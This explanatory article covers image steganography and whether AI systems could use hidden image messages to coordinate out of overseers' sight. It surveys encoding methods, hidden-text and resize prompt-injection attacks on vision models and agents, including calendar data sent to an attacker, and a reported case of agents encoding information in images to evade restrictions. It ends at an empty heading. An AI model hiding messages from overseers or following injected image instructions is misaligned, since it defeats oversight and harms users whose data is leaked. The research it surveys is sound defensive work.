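# Hidden machine-readable messages in images and covert coordination between AI systems

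## Hidden messages and how AI systems handle images

*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 drew when told to hide a sentence in an ordinary-looking image. The picture looks to a person like a night sky over a lake, but the height of each star stands for a letter, and a model that looks for a message can read "The monster acts on the moonshine module".

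Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that its existence goes unnoticed. It is very old. Herodotus tells how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' plans from writing hidden under the wax of a tablet. AI models raise four new questions about steganography, which people often confuse, although a yes to one does not answer the next. Can a model read content in an image that a person misses? Can it write such content into an image of its own? Can two models share a code? Would they use the code to coordinate without their overseers' knowledge?

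### The prisoners' problem

Most of the vocabulary for hidden messages comes from a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their messages and will put them both in solitary confinement if any are encrypted. They need letters that look innocent but still carry the plan. Anderson and Petitcolas explain in *On the Limits of Steganography* (1998) that Simmons had a real case in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. This meant working out how a sensor could secretly send forbidden data along with the permitted data.

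Alice can also hide her message in a picture instead of a letter. She takes an ordinary photograph, called the cover image, and alters it slightly so that it carries her message, called the payload. Payload size is measured in bits. The altered picture she sends is called the stego image. An image generator doesn't need a photograph to start from, and in that case "cover image" means the ordinary picture Alice would have sent instead.

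Alice and Bob also share a secret key. Cryptographers usually assume, following Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule of 1883, that the warden knows the method but not the key. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as three algorithms. The first generates a key K. The second takes K, the message and the history of the channel, and returns the stego object. The third takes K, the stego object and the same history, and returns the message. In a simple image scheme, both sides feed K into a pseudorandom number generator, whose output determines which pixels carry the bits. The Russian spies whom the FBI arrested in June 2010 used roughly this method. According to Scientific American, they hid messages in the pixels of harmless-looking images on public websites, and a recipient had to know which binary digits to read.

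The night sky image uses no secret key, because Fable and its reader agreed on nothing beforehand. If both still arrive at the same code, they have a shared convention, but a warden with access to the same model may well arrive at it too.

A passive warden only looks at the traffic, whereas an active warden also alters it, whether or not an item seems suspicious. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" *Stego-Image Generator (SIG)* (2012) states that the warden may not distort an image so much that people notice, since most of the traffic is presumably innocent and somebody wants to use it. When the prisoners are AI models, the warden is whatever person or program inspects the images they exchange.

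### Encryption and watermarking

Encryption hides what a message means and leaves its existence in plain view. Its designers can usually count on the bits arriving intact. For prisoners this is little help, because the warden can block anything unreadable, and Yan and colleagues note that repressive governments can do the same with encrypted traffic. (Alice may of course encrypt her payload first and then hide it. Many schemes do both.)

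A watermark is a hidden mark, usually one that identifies an image's source, and is designed to survive alteration. Its existence can be public knowledge. According to Podilchuk and Delp (2001), the message is what has value in steganography and the picture is disposable, while in watermarking the picture is what the owner wants to protect. The two therefore fail in different ways. Anderson and Petitcolas consider steganography broken once the warden can tell that an object carries a hidden message, even if the warden cannot read it. An attacker on a copyright mark has to make it useless, for instance by removing it or by adding so many other marks that no court could tell which was genuine.

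In the experimental literature, evidence that a hidden signal is durable is not evidence that it is hard to detect, or vice versa. A watermark that survives heavy compression may be easy to detect statistically, and a signal that no test can detect may be lost the first time the image is resized.

### Undetectability, robustness and capacity

Undetectability is how hard it is to tell stego images from cover images. Invisibility to the eye is a much weaker property. Yan and colleagues trace the exact definition to work by Christian Cachin in 1998. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender transmits image x, and P_S(x) the probability that Alice does. The relative entropy between the two,

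D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

is zero exactly when the distributions are identical, and then no test whatever beats guessing. A later and looser definition asks only that no test with a realistic amount of computation does noticeably better than guessing. For photographs nobody can write P_C down, which is one reason why claims of undetectability there usually rest on the detectors that somebody happened to try.

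Robustness is how much alteration a hidden message survives. Capacity is how many bits an image can carry under stated limits on detection and error. A capacity figure means little without those limits, as the oldest digital method shows. Each pixel of a colour image has three brightness values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. Alice overwrites the last binary digit of each value with a bit of her message, which changes the value by at most one, too little for the eye to see. At three bits per pixel, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds 3,145,728 bits, or about 390 kilobytes, enough for a short novel. Yet Anderson and Petitcolas call such a message trivial for an alert third party to detect and remove, and almost any filter scrambles the last digits.

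Schemes designed to avoid detection carry much less data. Adaptive methods choose changes that minimise a measure of distortion, and according to *RFNNS* (2025) they typically carry at most half a bit per pixel to remain hard to detect. That limit is a sixth of the figure above, and the lower capacity adds little robustness.

Robustness costs more. In a method by the name of patchwork, which Podilchuk and Delp describe, the key selects two sets of N pixels each. The sender raises the brightness of every pixel in set A by one and lowers every pixel in set B by one. Bob adds up the N differences between A and B. In an unmarked image the sum should come out near zero, and in a marked one near 2N. Suppose Alice sends a 1 in this way and a 0 by swapping the sets. How many pixels does one bit need? If brightness ran evenly from 0 to 255, the difference between two random pixels would have a standard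 deviation of about 104, and the sum over N pairs one of about 104√N. For the signal to stand three standard deviations clear of zero,

2N = 3 × 104√N, so N ≈ 24,000 pairs.

The same picture that held three million bits now holds about 21. Real photographs vary less than this calculation assumes, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below three million. In return, the bits survive light random noise, which averages out over thousands of pixels. Alice can recover some capacity by changing each pixel by five levels instead of one. N then falls by a factor of 25 and the picture holds about 540 bits, but the changes are easier to detect.

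Podilchuk and Delp give the general reason for the conflict. A message in the parts of an image that people do not notice is easy to remove, because removing it does not visibly harm the picture. Putting the message in more noticeable parts makes it hard to remove but risks visible damage. Newer watermarking methods have reduced this conflict but not eliminated it. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, found that some recent ones carry more bits with no loss of visual quality, and that they are increasingly limited by robustness. That finding is based on visual quality, so it does not show that the extra bits would escape a statistical test.

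### How an image enters a model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, does not receive the image file as a list of pixel values that it can look up. Software first resizes the image to dimensions the model accepts. It then cuts the image into square patches. In one common early design the image measures 224 by 224 pixels and each patch 16 by 16, which makes 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 brightness values. The model multiplies this list x by a matrix W of learned weights and adds a vector p that marks the position of the patch:

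v = Wx + p.

Further layers combine the 196 vectors with one another, and the language model then processes the results alongside the vectors that represent words. Newer models accept larger images and differ in patch size, but they follow much the same steps.

Of these steps, resizing damages a hidden message the most. If the software halves the width and height, each new pixel is typically an average of four old ones, and nobody can tell from it which of the four Alice altered. A payload in the last binary digits is usually destroyed before the model processes the image. In effect the input software is an active warden, though nobody put it there for that purpose. Large features survive better. In the night sky, neighbouring letters are five units of height apart, so if a unit is a pixel, they are still two and a half pixels apart after the image is halved.

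Small changes that survive the resizing reach the model, but their effect is usually weak. Changing one pixel by one brightness level moves v only slightly, and training on captions and questions does little to make the later layers preserve this difference. However, someone who knows W can look for small changes that add up to a large effect.

A model with access to the image file can also bypass this process by writing a program that reads the exact pixel values. The models that decoded Fable's drawings had Python tools for examining the finished images, as Dellinger notes in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (2026). Anyone claiming that a model can or cannot read a hidden message therefore needs to state whether the model could examine the file with code.

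### How a model puts an image out

Models produce images by several routes, and these differ in how much of the picture the model controls.

Most photorealistic AI images come from a generator that works on a latent, a compressed array of numbers. A diffusion model, the best-known kind, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, a latent of 16,384 numbers became a picture with 786,432 brightness values, so the decoder supplied most of the fine detail. A chatbot that calls such a generator writes the prompt and perhaps picks a few settings. It controls the subject, the style and, loosely, the layout, but not the exact position of an object or the value of any pixel. Whoever runs the generator's code has far more control, because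 they can choose the starting noise and edit the latent. In some systems the language model produces the latent itself, piece by piece, which gives it a level of control somewhere between that of the chatbot and that of whoever runs the code.

A chatbot that can only supply a prompt can still choose among the resulting images. If it requests sixteen versions of a picture and forwards one, its choice can convey up to four bits to a recipient who knows the selection rule.

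A language model can also make an image by writing drawing code, such as SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes shapes by coordinates. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of a house-shaped menu icon whose outline is a single line of code with a dozen pen movements. The model sets everything the format can express, and Kezin and colleagues list shape, height, width, colour and rotation. If it puts a star at height 35 or 40, the star will appear there. A separate program, the renderer, turns the code into pixels and decides how to blend colours along edges, so the model has precise control over the geometry but much less over the last digits of the pixel values. The source text can also contain comments or shapes outside the frame, which don't show in the picture and are lost in a screenshot.

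There is some evidence that language models have some grasp of what their code will look like. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic research that found internal features (patterns of activity that go with a concept) that respond to eyes, whether in faces made of typed characters, in SVG code or in prose. This suggests a link between the code and the thing it depicts, but it does not show that a model can judge whether a person would find the drawing suspicious.

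Finally, an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by using software, can run an image-editing program or write one. It can then set every value in the file, encrypt the payload, spread it with a key and add error-correcting codes, steps that are hard to manage through a prompt. The last-digit method takes perhaps a dozen lines of Python. An agent has the most control but also leaves the most evidence, because its commands are normally logged where an overseer can read them. An overseer can also inspect the source of drawing code, but a prompted generator may leave nothing to inspect except an innocent prompt and the picture.

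### Where agents pass images to one another

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes personal assistants that schedule appointments with each other, trading agents that negotiate on markets, and agents that operate a computer and interact with other services. Some of these agents exchange messages directly, while others only change a shared environment, such as a website or a message board. Agents can share images in either way. An agent that operates a computer commonly receives the screen as screenshots, so a chart that one agent puts on a web page enters another agent's input as pixels, even if the two never message each other.

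Generated pictures can also pass between models from different companies with little human inspection, as they did in the making of claudia.gallery's four-minute film *Fable* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 painted 13 set designs in SVG. OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst made 61 stills, including first and last frames and versions of the designs as pop-up books and life-size sets. The video model Seedance 2.5 then generated 84 takes. One person wrote the brief, approved the plan and chose the song, while Claude handled the production. Nothing suggests that any of these pictures hid a message, and rebuilding a design in an image generator would probably destroy a code that depends on exact heights.

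Dellinger reports that during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions on what they could do.

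## Content in images that models read and people miss

A model can respond to content in an image that people miss. Sometimes this is ordinary text that is too faint or small for a person to notice, or text that appears only after the system shrinks the image. Some images contain pixel patterns, found by optimisation, that change what the model does even though they hold no readable text.

Nearly all the evidence comes from research on prompt injection, in which somebody adds content to a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. In these experiments, the sender is a human attacker and the receiver is an unwitting model. The experiments usually count an attack as successful if the model did what the attacker wanted, which is not the same as receiving a message.

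### Faint and tiny text

Black text laid over a white background at 2% opacity lowers the brightness of each pixel under a letter from 255 to about 250. A person will probably see a blank area. A five-level change in a single pixel would hardly affect a model, but the stroke of a letter darkens many neighbouring pixels together, and models seem to be good at picking out such shapes. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) cites work that identified components specialised in recognising letter patterns in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

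Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested faint text on models that operate phones from screenshots. At 2% opacity, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V extracted a short sentence in all 20 trials, and two other models did so in 19 and 18. The team also hid text by changing its colour but not its brightness, because people are much less sensitive to small shifts in colour. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro could read text that differed from its background by one level out of 255, and Claude Opus 4.5 needed two levels.

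These numbers are not conclusive. Nobody showed the images to people, so the claim that text below about 5% opacity is invisible rests on Campbell and Robson's 1968 experiments with faint striped patterns. The opacity test also used the same bland sentence in every trial, so a model that read half of it could have guessed the rest.

Random text rules out such guesses. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, gave seven current models an eye exam with codes of five characters drawn from 22 letters and digits, so that a lucky guess succeeds about once in five million attempts. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read capital letters six pixels tall or smaller at least half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 4.2 pixels, which is about a millimetre on a desktop monitor with 96 pixels to the inch. A person can read letters of that size when looking for them,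 but could easily overlook them in a busy picture. (The codes were black on white with a red ring around them, so the exam measured legibility and not whether a model would find the text unprompted.)

The smallest text a model can read gets larger as the image does, because the services shrink large images. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, Sonnet needed letters 12 pixels tall. No model read any code correctly when the text was less than half the size that model could usually read.

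People can also miss text because the screen never displays it. Many phone displays have rounded corners, but a screenshot is a full rectangle that includes the cut-off corners. All five phone agents that Zhang and colleagues tested read text placed there.

### Hidden text as an instruction

A model that can read a sentence in an image will not necessarily follow it. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions into everyday photographs, telling GPT-4-turbo to ignore the picture and output a fixed string. When the letters were bright purple, two of the twelve wordings worked every time, and the least effective worked 73% of the time.

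They then blended the text into the background. When they adjusted each pixel of the text separately to match the photograph underneath, the attack never succeeded more than 10% of the time. Matching each letter to its own patch of background raised the best result to 25%. The most effective method gave the whole text one uniform colour, slightly brighter than the average of a smooth region. It worked in 41% of attempts, or 64% when the text also named the objects that the model should ignore. Without the extra brightness, the 64% fell to 18%. The model needs a consistent edge to read the text, and a person could notice that edge too.

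The 64% figure probably overstates the general danger. GPT-4-turbo was already an old model, and it received the image without a user question, so it had no other request to follow. No one checked how often people missed the text at the setting that produced the 64%.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, included a competing question. Zhu asked the open model Llava-Next-72B to choose the correct breed from four answers for each of 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Without interference, it was right 91% of the time. Zhu then added faint text telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. When each brightness value could change by at most 8 levels, the model gave that answer in up to 37.6% of cases. At 32 levels, which is much easier to see, the rate reached 76.6%. The trade-off between visibility and reliability therefore isn't limited to GPT-4-turbo or to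 tests without a competing question.

### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Besides destroying fine detail, resizing can bring out content that a person could not see at full size.

The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour sampling. To reduce an image from 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 512 by 512, the software divides it into blocks of four by four pixels, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other fifteen. The discarded pixels make up most of what a person sees, but they do not affect the result. Someone who knows which pixel the software keeps in each block can therefore store one picture in the kept pixels and a different one in the rest.

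Text can be hidden in a white area by blackening the one pixel that survives the reduction in each block inside a letter. At full size, each of these blocks has one black pixel and fifteen white ones, so its average brightness is (15 × 255 + 0) / 16 ≈ 239, and from a normal distance the letter looks very pale grey. After the reduction, the letter is solid black on white. If the software had averaged each block instead of picking one pixel, the letter would have stayed pale.

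Most systems shrink images with less crude methods. Bilinear reduction typically computes each new pixel from four old ones and bicubic from sixteen, but both weight the old pixels unequally, so a few still count far more than their neighbours. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits exploited this. Software libraries implement the same method in slightly different ways, so the firm first sent test images (checkerboards, concentric circles, slanted edges) to work out how each system shrank them. It could then craft images whose text appeared only after shrinking.

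In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool, and the model sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool's settings let it act without asking for confirmation. The firm also reports success against Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so users never saw the version the model received. These demonstrations show that the attack was possible on real products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

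According to Vohra and Xu, newer Claude models receive large images at no more than 2,576 pixels on the long side, and Gemini fits every image to a token limit. The two OpenAI models they tested accept an image at full size by default or reject it, so there is no resizing to exploit unless somebody chooses a different setting. Whether hidden text can still appear on Claude or Gemini depends on both the final image size and how the software combines pixels.

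Shrinking an image can also let models read text that people could already read at full size. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images, each with one text drawn in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading in the same place. At 512 by 512 pixels, ten human readers got 96.3% of the shaded texts exactly right. Six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, transcribed the outlines instead, and none got more than 1% of the shaded texts right, even with an explanation of what to look for. At 64 by 64 pixels the outlines disappeared, and the same models read between 94% and 100% of the shaded texts.

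People can also read some text better than models do. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that, in several writing systems, models that are almost perfect on clean text do badly on distorted text that people still read easily. A person could use this gap to hide text from models, but it would not obviously help two models hide something from a person.

### Pixel patterns found by optimisation

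Suppose somebody randomly raises or lowers each of the 768 brightness values in an image patch by one level. The effects on the patch's vector mostly cancel, and if the weights that multiply the values are of similar size, the total effect on one entry of the vector is typically about √768 ≈ 28 times that of a single change. Somebody who knows the weights can instead raise each value that has a positive weight and lower each one that has a negative weight. The effects then all add up, to about 768 times that of a single change. The picture looks no different, but the effect on that entry is about 28 times larger than with random changes.

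The optimised patterns extend this idea from one multiplication to the whole model. The attacker chooses an output y, made up of tokens (words or parts of words) y₁ to y_T, and looks for a small change δ to the image I that makes the model likely to produce exactly that output. With q for the accompanying text, the attacker minimises

L(δ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | I + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

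The sum is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of y in turn, and the limit ε keeps every brightness value close to the original. To find δ, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each brightness value makes y more likely. The attacker then changes each value slightly in that direction, cuts any total change that exceeds ε back to ε, and repeats the process. This requires the model's weights, or at least gradients computed from them. An outsider with that access creates the pattern, and the model responds to it without having agreed to a code or needing one.

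*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford and Linz, used this method against agents that operate a Windows computer through screenshots. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's output exactly matched a target program of 33 or 52 tokens.

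A patch optimised for one request and one screen always worked in that situation, often worked with a different request, and never worked with a different screen. Patches optimised over many requests and screens also worked on combinations they had not been optimised for. They succeeded every time when the agent always chose its most probable token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled more freely. One patch hijacked agents built on three versions of Llama 3.2 but failed on a fourth, even though the three included the instruction-tuned version of the fourth.

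That failure matters for commercial models because their weights are secret, so an outsider has to optimise the pattern on open models and hope that it carries over. In Zhu's experiment with pet photographs, patterns prepared on a smaller relative of the target model, or on the image encoder the two models shared, produced the intended wrong answer in at most 12.6% of cases.

### Results on commercial models

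*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for hidden content on commercial models. The attack combined faint text with a pattern optimised on three open image encoders. Across captioning and question-answering tasks, it succeeded 53% to 58% of the time on GPT-5 and 79% to 81% on Gemini 2.5, but only 2% to 8% on Claude 4.5. Another language model scored each answer's similarity to the target, with a fairly lenient success threshold of 0.3.

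*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) retested the method of Ding and colleagues on newer models and with a harder goal. A user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the image had to make the model either reveal private information or call a specific software tool with exactly the right arguments. The method worked in 10% of tool-call cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Two other methods that transfer patterns from open models never worked. Newer models and a stricter test probably both contributed to the drop. Chen and colleagues point to the number of possible outputs, which is far larger than for an image classifier. An attack on a classifier only has to move the image into one of a limited number of categories, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, and the attacker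 needs a specific one.

Visible text worked better than the pixel patterns when another model kept rewording it in response to the target's answers. Ordinary written instructions succeeded in at most 18% of cases on the three commercial models. With rewording, the success rate for tool calls rose to 47% on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For private information, it was 90% or higher on all three. Unlike the pixel patterns, the reworded text also worked on other models. Of the lines that worked on Claude, 43% worked on GPT-5.5 and 46% on Gemini without further changes.

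However, anyone who looks at the image can see that line. For the models of mid-2026, the content that reliably changes behaviour still seems to be mostly content that people can see. That could change, and Chen and colleagues' models are already older than the ones tested in Vohra and Xu's eye exam.

### Being steered, transcribing and decoding

These experiments measure different abilities, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. A signal steers a model if it changes what the model does. A model transcribes hidden text if it can report the words. It decodes a message if it recovers content that the sender chose freely and expressed in a form other than ordinary writing.

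A model can read instructions in an image without following them, so a failed injection is poor evidence that the model missed the text. Zhu put fully visible instructions on a photograph of a tiger and asked a range of models what the text was. All of them could answer, but only the larger ones (Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models) followed an instruction to say hello instead of describing the picture. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder instruction to respond as if the tiger were a cat. Ding and colleagues likewise found that their faint text had little effect unless someone asked the model whether the image contained text. Models may fail to follow such instructions because they treat writing in an image as part of the document and not as an order, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

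An image can also steer a model without containing any text to transcribe. The agents in Aichberger and colleagues' experiment wrote out a 52-token program that appeared nowhere on the screen. The attackers had chosen the program first and then searched for pixels that would make those particular models produce it, so the agents did not decode it from the patch. Each new program needs a new search, and the patch does not work on models left out of the search. The attackers also tested only two programs, too few to show that the method would work for every message.

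Decoding is harder for the model. To read the message in Fable's night sky, a model has to suspect that the stars carry data, work out the rule, measure each star and apply the rule correctly. If it reads each star correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 34 letters of that message right in only about 17% of attempts. It can correct a few mistakes from context if the message is an English sentence, but not if the message is encrypted.

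None of the injection experiments tests whether a model can decode a message, and even the random codes in Vohra and Xu's exam were ordinary printed characters. A model that can decode a message may also not be able to write one. The closest test of decoding as a separate skill uses text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), one model hides a message in a passage, a program checks whether the message can be reconstructed from it, and a second model tries to recover it. Models differed in how much difficulty they had extracting the message from the same passages, so an exchange may fail because of the second model rather than the first.

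## Neural networks trained to hide and recover data in images

Since 2017, researchers have trained neural networks in pairs, one to hide data in images and one to recover it, so that the receiver can decode the hidden message. The two networks learn the code during training. They had to improve on older methods, in which a person writes the rule for hiding the data.

### Overwriting the last binary digit

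The last-digit method replaces the least significant bit of each brightness value, which is 0 for even values and 1 for odd ones. Suppose three neighbouring values are 154, 201 and 88, and Alice wants to send the bits 1, 0, 1. She needs an odd value, an even one and an odd one, so she sends 155, 200 and 89. Bob checks which values are odd and reads 1, 0, 1. All three values changed here, but a random message changes only about half of them, because the rest already have the right last bit. One bit per value gives the 3,145,728 bits mentioned earlier for a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

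The message is fragile because a change of one level reverses a bit, and JPEG compression shifts many values by several levels.

This method is also easy to detect. It can turn 154 into 155 or 155 into 154, but never 155 into 156, so values change only within fixed pairs. Suppose an untouched photograph has 900 values of 154 and 600 of 155. If Alice fills the image with an encrypted message, each of those 1,500 values is equally likely to end up odd or even, so both counts move to about 750. The counts in every other pair even out in the same way. Untouched photographs rarely have such well-matched pairs across the whole range, so a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from expected ones, can detect the change without any information about the message.

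### Putting the changes where they cost least

Adaptive methods avoid the parts of a picture where changes stand out statistically. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, describe the usual framework. Each pixel i has a cost εᵢ, which is low in gravel or foliage and high in a clear sky, where a detector can predict a pixel from its neighbours. Alice wants to send a given number of bits at the lowest expected total cost. If each change simply switches the last digit, the best she can do is to change pixel i with probability

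πᵢ = e^(−λεᵢ) / (1 + e^(−λεᵢ)).

She lowers λ for a long message and raises it for a short one. With λ = 1, a gravel pixel of cost 0.5 changes 38% of the time and can carry up to 0.96 bits. A sky pixel of cost 5 changes 0.7% of the time and carries at most 0.06 bits.

Bob does not know which pixels Alice changed, so the code has to work without that knowledge. Suppose Bob reads two bits from three pixels. The first bit is 1 if the last binary digits of pixels one and two differ, and the second is 1 if those of pixels two and three differ. The values 154, 201 and 88 end in 0, 1 and 0 in binary, so Bob reads 1, 1. To send 0, 1 instead, Alice can change 154 to 155. If that pixel is in the sky, she can leave it alone and change the other two to 200 and 89. Bob reads 0, 1 either way. Practical schemes use syndrome-trellis codes, which apply this idea to a whole image.

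Adaptive methods differ mainly in how they calculate the cost. HUGO, from 2010, assigns low costs to changes along edges and in strong texture, and the later WOW uses a bank of filters to find areas that are hard to predict. Researchers first wrote such cost functions by hand and later trained networks to produce them. Wu and Wang had a language model write them as short programs. They scored each program against a trained detector and gave the better ones back to the model to improve. The resulting cost functions resisted detection significantly better than existing ones. The language model only designed the cost functions and did not hide or read any messages.

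### How HiDDeN trains an encoder and a decoder

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, replaced the whole hand-written procedure with neural networks. Most later systems follow the same recipe.

In each training step, an encoder network receives a cover image and a random string of bits. It copies the full string to every pixel position, so that any part of the picture can carry any bit, and outputs an altered image of the same size, called the stego image. A noise layer damages the stego image, for example by blurring it, cropping it or imitating compression. The decoder network receives only the damaged image and outputs one number per bit, which rounds to 0 or 1. A third network, the critic, receives cover and stego images and estimates which ones carry a message.

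The encoder and decoder share a single loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

Loss = ‖M − M′‖² / L + λ_I ‖I − I′‖² / N + λ_G G.

M is the L-bit message and M′ is the decoder's output. I is the cover image, I′ is the stego image, and N is the number of brightness values in each. G is a penalty that grows as the critic becomes more confident that I′ carries a message. The weights λ_I and λ_G were 0.7 and 0.001 in the watermarking experiments.

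The first term rewards accurate recovery, but on its own it would let the encoder print the bits across the picture as a barcode. The second term keeps the stego image close to the cover, but on its own it is smallest when the encoder changes nothing and sends no message. It also penalizes a five-level change equally in a clear sky and in gravel, although people notice only the one in the sky. The third term corrects for this using a critic, a network trained alongside the other two with the opposite aim of telling covers from stego images. When the team trained a model without the critic, its images had visible flaws.

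After each batch of images, the training software calculates how a slight change to each weight in the encoder and decoder would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the encoder, this calculation runs backwards from the decoder's errors through the noise layer. JPEG compression disrupts the calculation because it rounds numbers, and a slight change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards. The team therefore trained with substitutes for JPEG that discard the finer components of the image instead of rounding them. A model trained without distortion got 50% of the bits right after real JPEG compression, the same as guessing. Training with a substitute raised this to 85%.

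That robustness made the images worse. Researchers usually measure the change to an image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r) decibels,

where r is the root-mean-square change in brightness levels. A score of 30 decibels means a typical change of about eight levels, 40 decibels about two and a half, and 50 decibels less than one. For the brightness channel, HiDDeN scored 44.6 decibels when trained without distortion and 30.1 with one of the JPEG stand-ins. PSNR says little about undetectability, though. Last-digit replacement scores about 51 decibels, higher than any network in this section, and the chi-squared test still catches it.

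HiDDeN's capacity also fell. In the secrecy experiments, which applied no distortion, it hid 52 bits in each 16 by 16 pixel greyscale patch, or 0.2 bits per pixel, with fewer than one error in 100,000 bits. In the watermarking experiments, it hid 30 bits in a 128 by 128 pixel colour image, about a hundredth as many bits per pixel.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a detector could find the messages. When trained on examples from the exact model Alice used, it was right 98% of the time. They then trained it on examples from five other HiDDeN models and tested it on a sixth. These models differed only in their random starting weights, but the detector's accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 70% on HUGO and 68% on WOW. Keeping the exact weights secret therefore gave some of the protection of a secret key. But this was one detector working from small samples, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues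 (2026) found in *Stego Battlefield* that newer detectors identify HiDDeN images almost perfectly if they can train on examples from the same source.

### More bits, or bits that survive a camera

A year before HiDDeN, Shumeet Baluja had trained networks to hide one full-size colour photograph inside another. One network prepares the secret picture, a second blends it into the cover and a third recovers it. According to *Multi-Image Steganography Using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the networks compress the secret and spread it over all the available bits of the cover, not just the least significant ones.

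*A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) gives the method a capacity of 24 bits per pixel, the bit depth of the secret image, against less than 0.5 for HUGO. These numbers are not really comparable, because the cover carries far fewer than 24 freely chosen bits per pixel. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, and the recovered picture only has to look right. An encrypted message has no such regularities to exploit. The survey calls this kind of work "basic data hiding" rather than steganography because the work aims for capacity.

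In *SteganoGAN*, Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) returned to hiding arbitrary bits and tried to fit in as many as possible. HiDDeN copies the whole message to every pixel, which makes long messages impractical. At one bit per pixel, the message for a 360 by 480 pixel image is 172,800 bits long, and copying it to all 172,800 pixels produces nearly 30 billion numbers. SteganoGAN instead gives each pixel its own few bits.

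With six bits per pixel on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, SteganoGAN's decoder got 87% of the bits right. Some of the capacity must then go to error correction. The team estimated what was left by multiplying by 1 − 2p, where p is the error rate, and arrived at 4.4 bits per pixel. This seems too generous. If errors strike each bit independently, Shannon's theorem limits the usable share to

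1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0.44 when p = 0.13. That leaves about 2.7 bits per pixel. SteganoGAN does slightly better by this measure at five bits per pixel and 92% accuracy, with about 3.0. (If the errors cluster in certain places, a cleverer code might recover more.) On the smoother landscapes of another collection, Div2K, even the team's own formula gives at most 2.6.

Three bits per pixel would still be a lot if nobody could detect them. StegExpose, a free tool that combines the chi-squared test with three similar ones, did little better than guess on SteganoGAN images. This is weak evidence that the images are hard to detect, because those tests look for traces of last-digit replacement, which SteganoGAN doesn't use. A harder test used a neural detector trained on images from other copies of SteganoGAN. Holding that detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random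 stego image above a random cover image) to 0.8 meant hiding at most two bits per pixel.

In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) gave up nearly all of that capacity so that a message could survive being printed and photographed. During training, they tilted, blurred and recoloured the images, added noise and compressed them. To test the system, they printed 105 images on three printers, displayed them on three kinds of screen, and photographed each version with three cameras. The decoder recovered an average of 98.7% of bits across the 1,890 photographs. Each image of 400 by 400 pixels carried 100 bits, which left 56 for the message after error correction. On prints photographed with a phone, HiDDeN recovered 65% of its bits. Baluja's method, retrained to hide a grid of bits, recovered 51%, and StegaStamp's own network did no better when trained without the distortions.

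SteganoGAN stores several thousand times more data per pixel than StegaStamp. StegaStamp also changed its images more, by nearly ten brightness levels for a 100-bit message and about 21 for a 200-bit one, and the changes were sometimes visible in large smooth areas. Its encoder began adding distracting patterns that nobody had designed along the edges of the picture, perhaps because they helped the decoder find the picture's position. The team had to raise the penalty for changes near the edges.

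### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

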